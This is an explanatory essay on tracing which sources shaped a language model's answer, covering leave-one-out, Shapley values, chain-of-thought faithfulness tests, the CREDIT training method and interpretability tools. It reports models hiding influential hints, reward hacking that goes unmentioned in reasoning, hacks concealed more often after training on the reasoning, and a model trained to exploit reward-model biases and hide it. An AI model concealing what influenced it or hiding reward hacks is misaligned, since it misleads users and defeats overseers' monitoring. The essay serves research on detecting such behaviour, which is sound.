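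*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out. It estimates the effect of deleting each token, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. The paper also proves that no algorithm of the same general type can do substantially better.

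The algorithm fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them, and measures how the model's output responds to small changes. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of fading several tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. The researchers found behaviour consistent with this in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on a simple retrieval task. Whether it holds for the largest models is unknown. Because the algorithm is a faster way to compute leave-one-out, its results can still be badly misleading when passages repeat each other.

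### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose a chatbot retrieves two pages that both state that a museum closes on Mondays, and answers that it is closed on Mondays. The probability of this answer is 0.9 with either page or both, and 0.1 with neither. Deleting just one page leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives each page a score of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.8.

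Software that trimmed the context based on those zeros could delete both pages and lose the fact. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example of leave-one-out failing on repeated material, and uses the Shapley value instead to choose what to keep.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. In the example with two pages, a page's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the probability, averaged over every order in which the pages can be added one at a time to an empty context.

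| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For n passages the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other passages and v(S) is the probability of the answer given only that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which applies the formula to the documents behind a generated summary, sets out why people consider it fair. The credits add up to the total effect, documents that contribute equally get equal credit, and a document that never contributes gets none. Together with a rule for adding up credit across separate tasks, these conditions leave the Shapley value as the only possible division.

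ContextCite falls between the two methods. Its random subsets sometimes leave out both pages, so it can detect that the pages matter. Without the penalty, a linear model fitted to all four combinations would give A and B equal positive weights, but it would predict the wrong probabilities.

| Pages kept | Actual probability | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Only one | 0.90 | 0.75 |
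| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The linear model predicts that deleting one page will do some harm, when it does none. More copies make the problem worse. If ten pages state the fact, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten, so 32 subsets have about a 3% chance of including such a case. Without such a case, the answer's probability doesn't change, and all ten pages get a weight of about zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this sort of problem and suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few held-back subsets, but that would help here only if one of those subsets happened to leave out all ten pages.

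Calculating exact Shapley values for ten passages requires testing all 1,024 subsets, and each further passage doubles the number, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with a standard estimator of Shapley values, ContextCite found more influential sources, especially when both methods used few subsets.

An equal split also hides the redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) does the same sum for two identical models in a group and objects that each gets half the credit although the group could do without either one. For tracing slant, the division among copies is a more serious problem. If ten websites reprint one press release, each gets a tenth of its influence, and a single independent article can rank above all of them. A tester who recognises the copies can avoid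 this by treating them as one source and deleting them together. (Redundancy among training documents is harder to deal with, because nobody can simply delete a document and ask again.)

### Instructions that the user cannot see

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

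This is the company's own account, and it didn't name the person responsible. But the account explains why the same subject suddenly turned up in so many unrelated conversations, which a change in users' questions could not. People noticed because the replies were so obviously off topic. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, as would one that made a travel website's chatbot mention filter bottles whenever someone asked about tap water.

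xAI could test such an instruction by deleting it and running the same questions again. The user can't, because the software adds the instruction after the user presses "send", and nothing the user types will take it out. Asking the chatbot to ignore its instructions is no substitute, since that adds a new sentence to the context and leaves the old one in place. Most chat services also don't display the probability of a given answer, which ContextCite needs.

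An outsider with some technical skill can send the same question to the model through the company's service for developers, with no system prompt or a different one. If the answer differs from the consumer product's, something in that product probably affected it, but the cause may be the search tool, a filter or a different version of the model rather than the system prompt. A published system prompt helps more, because a tester can send it with the question and remove one line at a time. The tester still has to trust that the published text is complete and in use.

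Users can still experiment with their own words. They can ask the question again in neutral terms, then with the opposite assumption, and repeat each version several times to allow for ordinary variation. If the answer stays the same, the wording probably didn't produce it, but a hidden instruction, a retrieved page or the training data still could have. Users can also ask the chatbot what influenced its answer, but they have no removal test to check the reply.

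## Whether models report what influenced them

Chatbots usually give an explanation when users ask what shaped an answer, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model generates the explanation and the chain of thought in the same way as any other text, so neither necessarily matches what influenced the answer. Removal tests like those in the previous section can check this.

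### The hint test

To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's written response mentions the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers in which the model mentions the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 50 of those, the score is 25%, because the other 800 answers don't count.

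Turpin and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early work on whether models report what influenced them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, if the question led to the reasoning and the reasoning alone led to the answer, a cue missing from the reasoning could not affect the answer. The cues did affect the answers, so the answers must depend on something missing from the reasoning.

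Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. The researchers also trained models on tasks where they could earn a high score through an illegitimate trick, which is called reward hacking. According to the forum version of the paper, the models learned the tricks but in most cases almost never mentioned them.

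### Mentions in the reasoning and in the answer

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and Anthropic's six kinds of hint. The hints included an expert's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and a leaked answer key. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

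How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A slanted web page that looks like ordinary background reading may be closer to a helpful hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. It searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords linked to each hint.

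| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In these cases, about a third of the answers mentioned the hint, and the share rises to 88% when mentions in the reasoning are also counted. The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword.

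Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. Part of the gap is probably due to chance, because the reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens and the keywords include common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear somewhere in a text of that length. But chance can't easily explain the results for the leaked answer key, where keywords like "stolen" and "unauthorized" appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases. The second paper also counts every answer that matched the hint, so it might include some wrong answers that the models would have picked without it.

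### Disagreements over measurement

Young's two papers report very different results for the professor's hint. In the keyword search, the professor's authority was mentioned in the reasoning, the answer or both in 97.6% of cases, more than for most other hints. When a model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the rate was 53.9%, one of the lowest among the hints. A model can write "the professor suggests A" and then argue for A as if it had worked the answer out alone. The keyword search counts this as a mention, but a strict judge may not count it as acknowledging the hint's influence.

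Judges disagree even when they look for the same thing. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor's hint, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Anthropic's 25% for one model therefore can't be compared directly with Young's 89.9% for another.

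Researchers also disagree about what a low score means. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating the chain of thought as an explanation of how a model reached its answer, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it this way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, where the reasoning may be accurate but leaves something out. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial record, but the omitted item may be the very source that someone tracing a slanted answer is looking for.

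The hint test also penalises a model only for failing to mention a hint that affected its answer. A model that mentioned the hint in every answer, including those the hint had not affected, would score 100%.

### Naming a source only when it mattered

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, count both kinds of mistake. They give a model a question with a piece of outside information, such as a user's guess, and record its answer. Then they ask the question four more times without the information. They call the information influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to and gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. They call it non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if it also gave that answer at least three times without the information. They leave out the few cases in between.

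This test removes information from the input, so it measures whether the model's answer depends on that information. Information that only makes the model surer of its answer counts as non-influential, and so does a user's wrong guess that prompts the model to correct them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that one response can't show whether a model describes its own behaviour accurately, because that depends on how its responses to different inputs relate. A test like this therefore needs several runs.

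Zhou and colleagues told each model to end with a line naming any information that its answer depended on, or "none". Leaving out influential information is an omission, and naming non-influential information is a false attribution. The overall score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential information named + share of non-influential information not named)

Suppose that users' guesses accompany 100 questions and influence 20 of the answers.

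| What the model does | Names the guess when it mattered | Doesn't name it when it didn't matter | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Never names it | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Flips a coin | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Mostly tells the cases apart | 16 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 88% | 0.85 |

A model that always names the guess gets all the influential cases right and all the others wrong, and one that never names it does the reverse, so both average 0.50 across the two kinds of case, the same as flipping a coin. Under plain accuracy, a model that never named the guess would score 80%, because most guesses made no difference.

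### Eleven frontier models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They posed each question once with a correct guess from the user and once with a wrong one, and both times the user said they were unsure. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Named the guess when it mattered | Named it when it didn't | Balanced accuracy |
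|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 mini mentioned the guess most of the time, whether or not it had influenced the answer, and most of the other models hardly ever mentioned it. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their answers either. A model classified each line by whether it mentioned the guess. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the classifications on 97.7% and 94.3% of the lines, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the low scores.

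Users' guesses rarely swayed these models, so the models seldom omitted a guess that had influenced them. Guesses influenced Claude Opus 5.5 in 126 of about 3,400 answers, and it failed to mention the guess in roughly 113 of those. The small open model Qwen3-8B, even after training to report influences, had 904 influenced answers and omitted the guess in about 290. It disclosed a much larger share of its influences than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but left more undisclosed because guesses swayed it far more often.

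### Training models to report dependence

The training method, which Zhou and colleagues call CREDIT, uses the removal test to produce training examples, so nobody has to label them by hand. A model answers thousands of questions that come with a user's guess, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The researchers test whether each piece of information influenced the answer, then correct only the last line of the response, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. If the information influenced the answer, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line reads "none". They then train the model further on the corrected responses.

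The table gives balanced accuracy on users' guesses. The first test used 105 trivia questions, and the larger one used the same 1,708 questions as the test of frontier models.

| Model | Small test, before | Small test, after | Large test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

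The increases to between 0.85 and 0.90 were measured on the small test, so the frontier models' scores of 0.50 to 0.66 are best compared with the last column. All four trained models scored higher than all eleven frontier models, although each was tested on its own set of influential cases. Even before training, Qwen3-14B scored 0.69 on the large test, higher than any frontier model.

Several comparisons on Qwen3-8B suggest that the improvement came from the correct labels. Training with the final lines shuffled among the examples left the score at 0.50. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name information only if its answer would change without it. A version trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning instead of its final line scored 0.74 on its reasoning, but its final line stayed at 0.50. This fits Young's finding that models often omit from their answers influences that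 they mention in their reasoning, and it suggests that training a model to acknowledge influences in one place doesn't make it do so in the other.

A simple rule, naming the guess as an influence whenever the answer agrees with it, does about as well as CREDIT overall. On the large test, it beat CREDIT for both DeepSeek models (0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79). The rule works because a model seldom gives a wrong answer that was suggested to it unless the suggestion caused it to. Readers can apply the rule themselves, since they can see whether the answer agrees with their guess.

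The model's report adds something only if it can distinguish answers that agree with the guess because of it from answers that would have agreed anyway. The simple rule scores 0.50 on this by construction. On the large test, the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.75, and the frontier models between 0.50 and 0.66. The improvement is real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

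The results also do not show that a model can observe its own workings. A simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted fairly well whether the suggestion had influenced the model, scoring 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the model's report raised the score to 0.87. The model may instead have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong without help. Such a report would still be useful to a reader, and Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports became more accurate.

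### The errors that remain

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses across six types of information. Of these, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions. Annotators examined 50 of each, and in 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, one user guessed that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times without the guess, but when given the guess, it answered J.R. Ewing and reported relying on nothing.

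In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model credited information that it hadn't needed. For example, after a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, the model reported that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion, although it had done so four times out of four. Both kinds of error were more common when the model's answers varied between runs.

The largest gap is in reporting the influence of the system prompt. The training examples included no system-prompt notes, and the trained Qwen3-8B failed to mention 72% of the system-prompt notes that influenced it. Its balanced accuracy on such notes was 0.63, compared with 0.62 before training. In another test, a note in the system prompt stated an answer as context. The trained model almost always repeated the answer, even when it was wrong, but named the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced it.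 A model like this would be little help to a user trying to discover an instruction like the one that affected Grok.

Adding system-prompt notes to the training might help, but Zhou and colleagues haven't tested this. Their results suggest that a model learns to report the types of information covered in its training and may get worse at reporting others. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on users' guesses, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. They also point out that someone could use the same labels to train a model to conceal influences.

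The training also made some responses contradict themselves. The reasoning often includes a draft of the last line. After training, the final version contradicted that draft 26% of the time, up from 2%. In one case, a false tag in the question's metadata named Fidel Castro as the leader Ramón Mercader assassinated (it was Trotsky). The model credited the tag in its reasoning but wrote "none" on the last line.

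Every question in the main tests has one short answer, which makes it easy to check whether the model adopted a suggestion. A paragraph about immigration has no single answer to check, and a page could slant it by changing the emphasis or choice of examples without changing any facts. CREDIT has not been tested on that kind of influence.

### Reasoning that is incomplete but informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that low scores on hint tests have led people to underestimate how informative a model's chain of thought is. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy the letter A from a hint, so we shouldn't expect the hint to appear there. If the model has to work something out in several steps, it is more likely to write them down.

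To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems instead of the multiple-choice questions. The problems were so hard that the models had failed them ten times out of ten. METR then presented each problem with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or hid it in a puzzle. When a model got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

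Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model passes if it writes out the steps that lead from the clue to the answer, even if it says the clue came from a dream. METR also found that models did not reliably mention the clue explicitly, even when it was complex.

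METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and decide whether the solver had used a clue, without telling it whether a clue was present. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one, including almost all of those with simple clues that the solver hadn't acknowledged. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that hadn't used a clue. If clue use were rare, say one solution in 100, only about a fifth of the flagged solutions would have used one.

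These results are encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, METR's main concern, but less so for detecting the influence of slanted sources. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is suspicious without a valid derivation, but a model needs no derivation to adopt a favourable adjective from a press release, and can probably do so as easily as it copies the letter A. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them without it.

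Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct answers with several steps of reasoning, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. For the small model Gemma-2-9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

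The first comparison is not quite fair because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others, so they also ran the missing combinations. False statements in school mathematics misled the model only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the type of change. The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model but was weaker in a DeepSeek model trained to reason, which was less likely to carry the error through.

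This supports METR's view that written reasoning matters more when the task is hard for the model. But a model may also follow a false step because it is unsure and easily persuaded. Among the exam subjects, the model was most easily misled on "global facts" (53.7%), a category that presumably tests knowledge more than long reasoning. The experiment shows only that the text written so far affects what comes next, and can't show whether the original reasoning left out a source that had shaped it.

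### Training on the reasoning at Google

Developers may be tempted to train models to write more acceptable reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that directly trained what the model wrote in its chain of thought. According to the passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

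If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs did, undisclosed hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone judging progress by the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of hacks in the second run, so something other than training on the reasoning may have made hacking more common. Google did both runs, and one pair of runs isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in another model.

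A developer who penalised a model for mentioning state media in its reasoning would run a similar risk. The model could stop mentioning state media while the articles still influenced its answers. The developer would have to remove the articles and check whether the answers changed, or examine the model's activations, to notice this.

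## Looking inside the model for the sources of an answer

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Researchers who can run the model can record these numbers, change some of them and see how this affects the answer. This sometimes shows things that neither the answer nor a removal test does, such as whether the model had worked out a figure before a tool returned one. Users of commercial chatbots can't do this because companies don't give them access to the activations.

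Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities.

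### How a small model adds a citation

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses this method to look for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it adds a citation.

Both prompts contained the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" One included a document with the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and the other included a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions were to cite the document as "[1]" if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from the model's own knowledge without a citation.

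Once the model has written "Kampala", it can open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let d be the raw score of the bracket minus the raw score of the full stop. The effect of copying activations is then

patching score = (d after patching − d with distractor) / (d with relevant document − d with distractor)

Suppose d is 4 in the run with the relevant document and −2 in the run with the distractor. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises d from −2 to 1, the patching score is 3/6, which means that the head's output restores half of the difference between the runs. The researchers also copied activations from the distractor run into the relevant one to find the parts of the model that are necessary for a citation.

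No single part of the model controls citation. Replacing the output of one attention head in layer 15 with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. But copying a head's output from the relevant run into the distractor run typically restored only 10% to 30% of it. This is probably because a citation requires several conditions at once, so disrupting one can prevent it, but supplying one is rarely enough.

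Copying the activations at just the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the model's preference for citing. The question is identical in both prompts, but the model processes the document first, so its activations at "Uganda" depend on whether the name has already appeared. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow cue, the same name appearing in the document and the question. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, they would have expected the activations at "Kampala" to be among the most important. Those activations had some effect but were not among the most important.

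This is a plausible mechanism for the Berlin example, in which a model answers from memory and cites a page that happens to agree. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the model checks other things too. The relevant documents named the subject of the question and the distractors were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would have tested whether the name alone is enough. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the word "Kampala", so they can't tell how much answering and citing rely on the same parts of the model.

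They did show that they could control citations by strengthening or weakening the parts they had found. When they multiplied the outputs of the parts that favour citation by 1.2, the model produced more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out. Multiplying the outputs of the parts needed for citation by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents but made the answers slightly less accurate. Across the full set of questions, strengthening these parts produced more correct citations but also slightly more incorrect ones.

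The repairs carried over only weakly to HotpotQA, a set of harder questions that require several documents, where the model had to cite every document it needed and no others. Strengthening the same parts raised the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still under 2%. Some failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

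A citation added this way isn't necessarily faithful. A model that already knows the capital of Uganda may cite the document more often without using it any more. The study also covers only one small model, and its detailed analysis used questions with one-fact answers. A long answer about immigration that draws on five web pages may involve other mechanisms.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how a model's parts combine to produce a particular output. They first train a second network to break the model's activations down into features, recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "ends in 91". The graph's nodes represent active features, input tokens and possible output tokens, and each edge represents one node's estimated effect on another. Researchers follow the strongest edges back from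 the output to form a hypothesis about how the model produced it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which an answer seemed to come from one source but mostly came from another. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result.

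In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, so it had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. Both this early answer and the tool's result affected the final output, but the early answer had the stronger effect. The user got the right number but would naturally have assumed the tool had calculated it.

Attribution graphs have gaps because the second network doesn't learn a feature for everything in the activations. Someone also has to interpret each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Each new output requires a new graph.

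### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe activations in ordinary sentences. They consist of two language models, a verbalizer that turns activations into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into activations. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the target model, the one under study, on some text and record its activations, h, at one token in one layer. For the Claude models, this layer was usually about two thirds of the way through.
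2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target model, writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which began as a copy of the target model's earlier layers. It produces an estimate of the original activations, ĥ.
4. Compute the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. Adjust the reconstructor to make the loss smaller, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small loss.

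A description that leaves out important information should make h harder to reconstruct. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of the activations over many texts. A reconstructor that always guessed this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

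The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It then checked for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

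One experiment tested the descriptions on a hidden instruction. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. This comparison, an ordinary removal test, shows that the answer depended on the formula.

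According to the descriptions, the model was also representing even numbers as rewarded. To test this, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the activations at the end of the formula. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had less effect. The wording therefore reflected something that influenced the answer. But the model's behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably with the public version.

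### English questions with Russian answers

The most useful case for tracing an output to training data came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One such message mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian.

The word "vodka" does not seem to explain this, because the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word had appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations that ended with the model switching to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

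The descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the post-training data into English but left the paired responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

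This is good evidence for their explanation, because they predicted an unusual fault before they found it. The direct test would be to train the model again without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. The method gave the researchers a hypothesis but didn't identify any documents, and they could check the hypothesis only because Anthropic has the training data.

### False statements and borrowed knowledge

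The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the target model was processing. For one passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. Further training improved the reconstruction but left the rate of false statements about the same.

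The researchers can check statements about the text against the text itself. They can't check a statement such as "the model suspects that this is a test" in the same way, and the rules that help with statements about the text may not help with statements like this one.

A more basic objection is that a verbalizer may reveal nothing specific to the target model. It is a language model with its own knowledge, so if it can work out the input from the activations, it can answer questions about that input without reporting anything the target model did with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on simple facts such as a country's currency, and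 compared them with a model that had only the text and the question.

| Method | What it received | Correct with Llama 3.1 8B | Correct with Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Activations at one token | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | Activations at every token | 64% | 61% |
| Ordinary prompt | The text itself | 64% | 68% |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. This worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. In a third experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, and the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge.

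These experiments show that a verbalizer can pass common tests without revealing anything about the target model's workings. They don't show that natural language autoencoders fail in this way, since Li and colleagues didn't test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that a model with the full text would probably do well on their benchmark tests and that a verbalizer could infer things that aren't in the activations. The objection is weaker against the Russian case, because that case led to a correct prediction about the training data. It would also be useful to check whether another model, given the English messages, guesses Russian too.

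The objection matters more for another of Anthropic's experiments. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. They then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The verbalizer's descriptions linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. With these descriptions, an AI agent could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data. The team hadn't reliably achieved this with other tools.

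However, the verbalizer had begun as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study and may have supplied the name from its own memory. That would still show that the study was in the model's training data, but it would be weaker evidence that the study had influenced the recipe. When the agent could search the pretraining documents directly, it often found the invented ones almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no further benefit.

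The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In long conversations, investigators have to choose which tokens to describe.

### A model designed to show its concepts

The methods so far try to explain a model after its developer has trained it. In Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company Guide Labs describes a model, Steerling-8B, that it designed to be easier to explain. Before the model scores possible tokens, it expresses its activations as a sum of three parts. One consists of concepts with human-readable labels, another of concepts that the model learned without labels, and the last is a remainder. Because the final step simply adds these parts together,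 the raw score of any token y splits exactly:

score(y) = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

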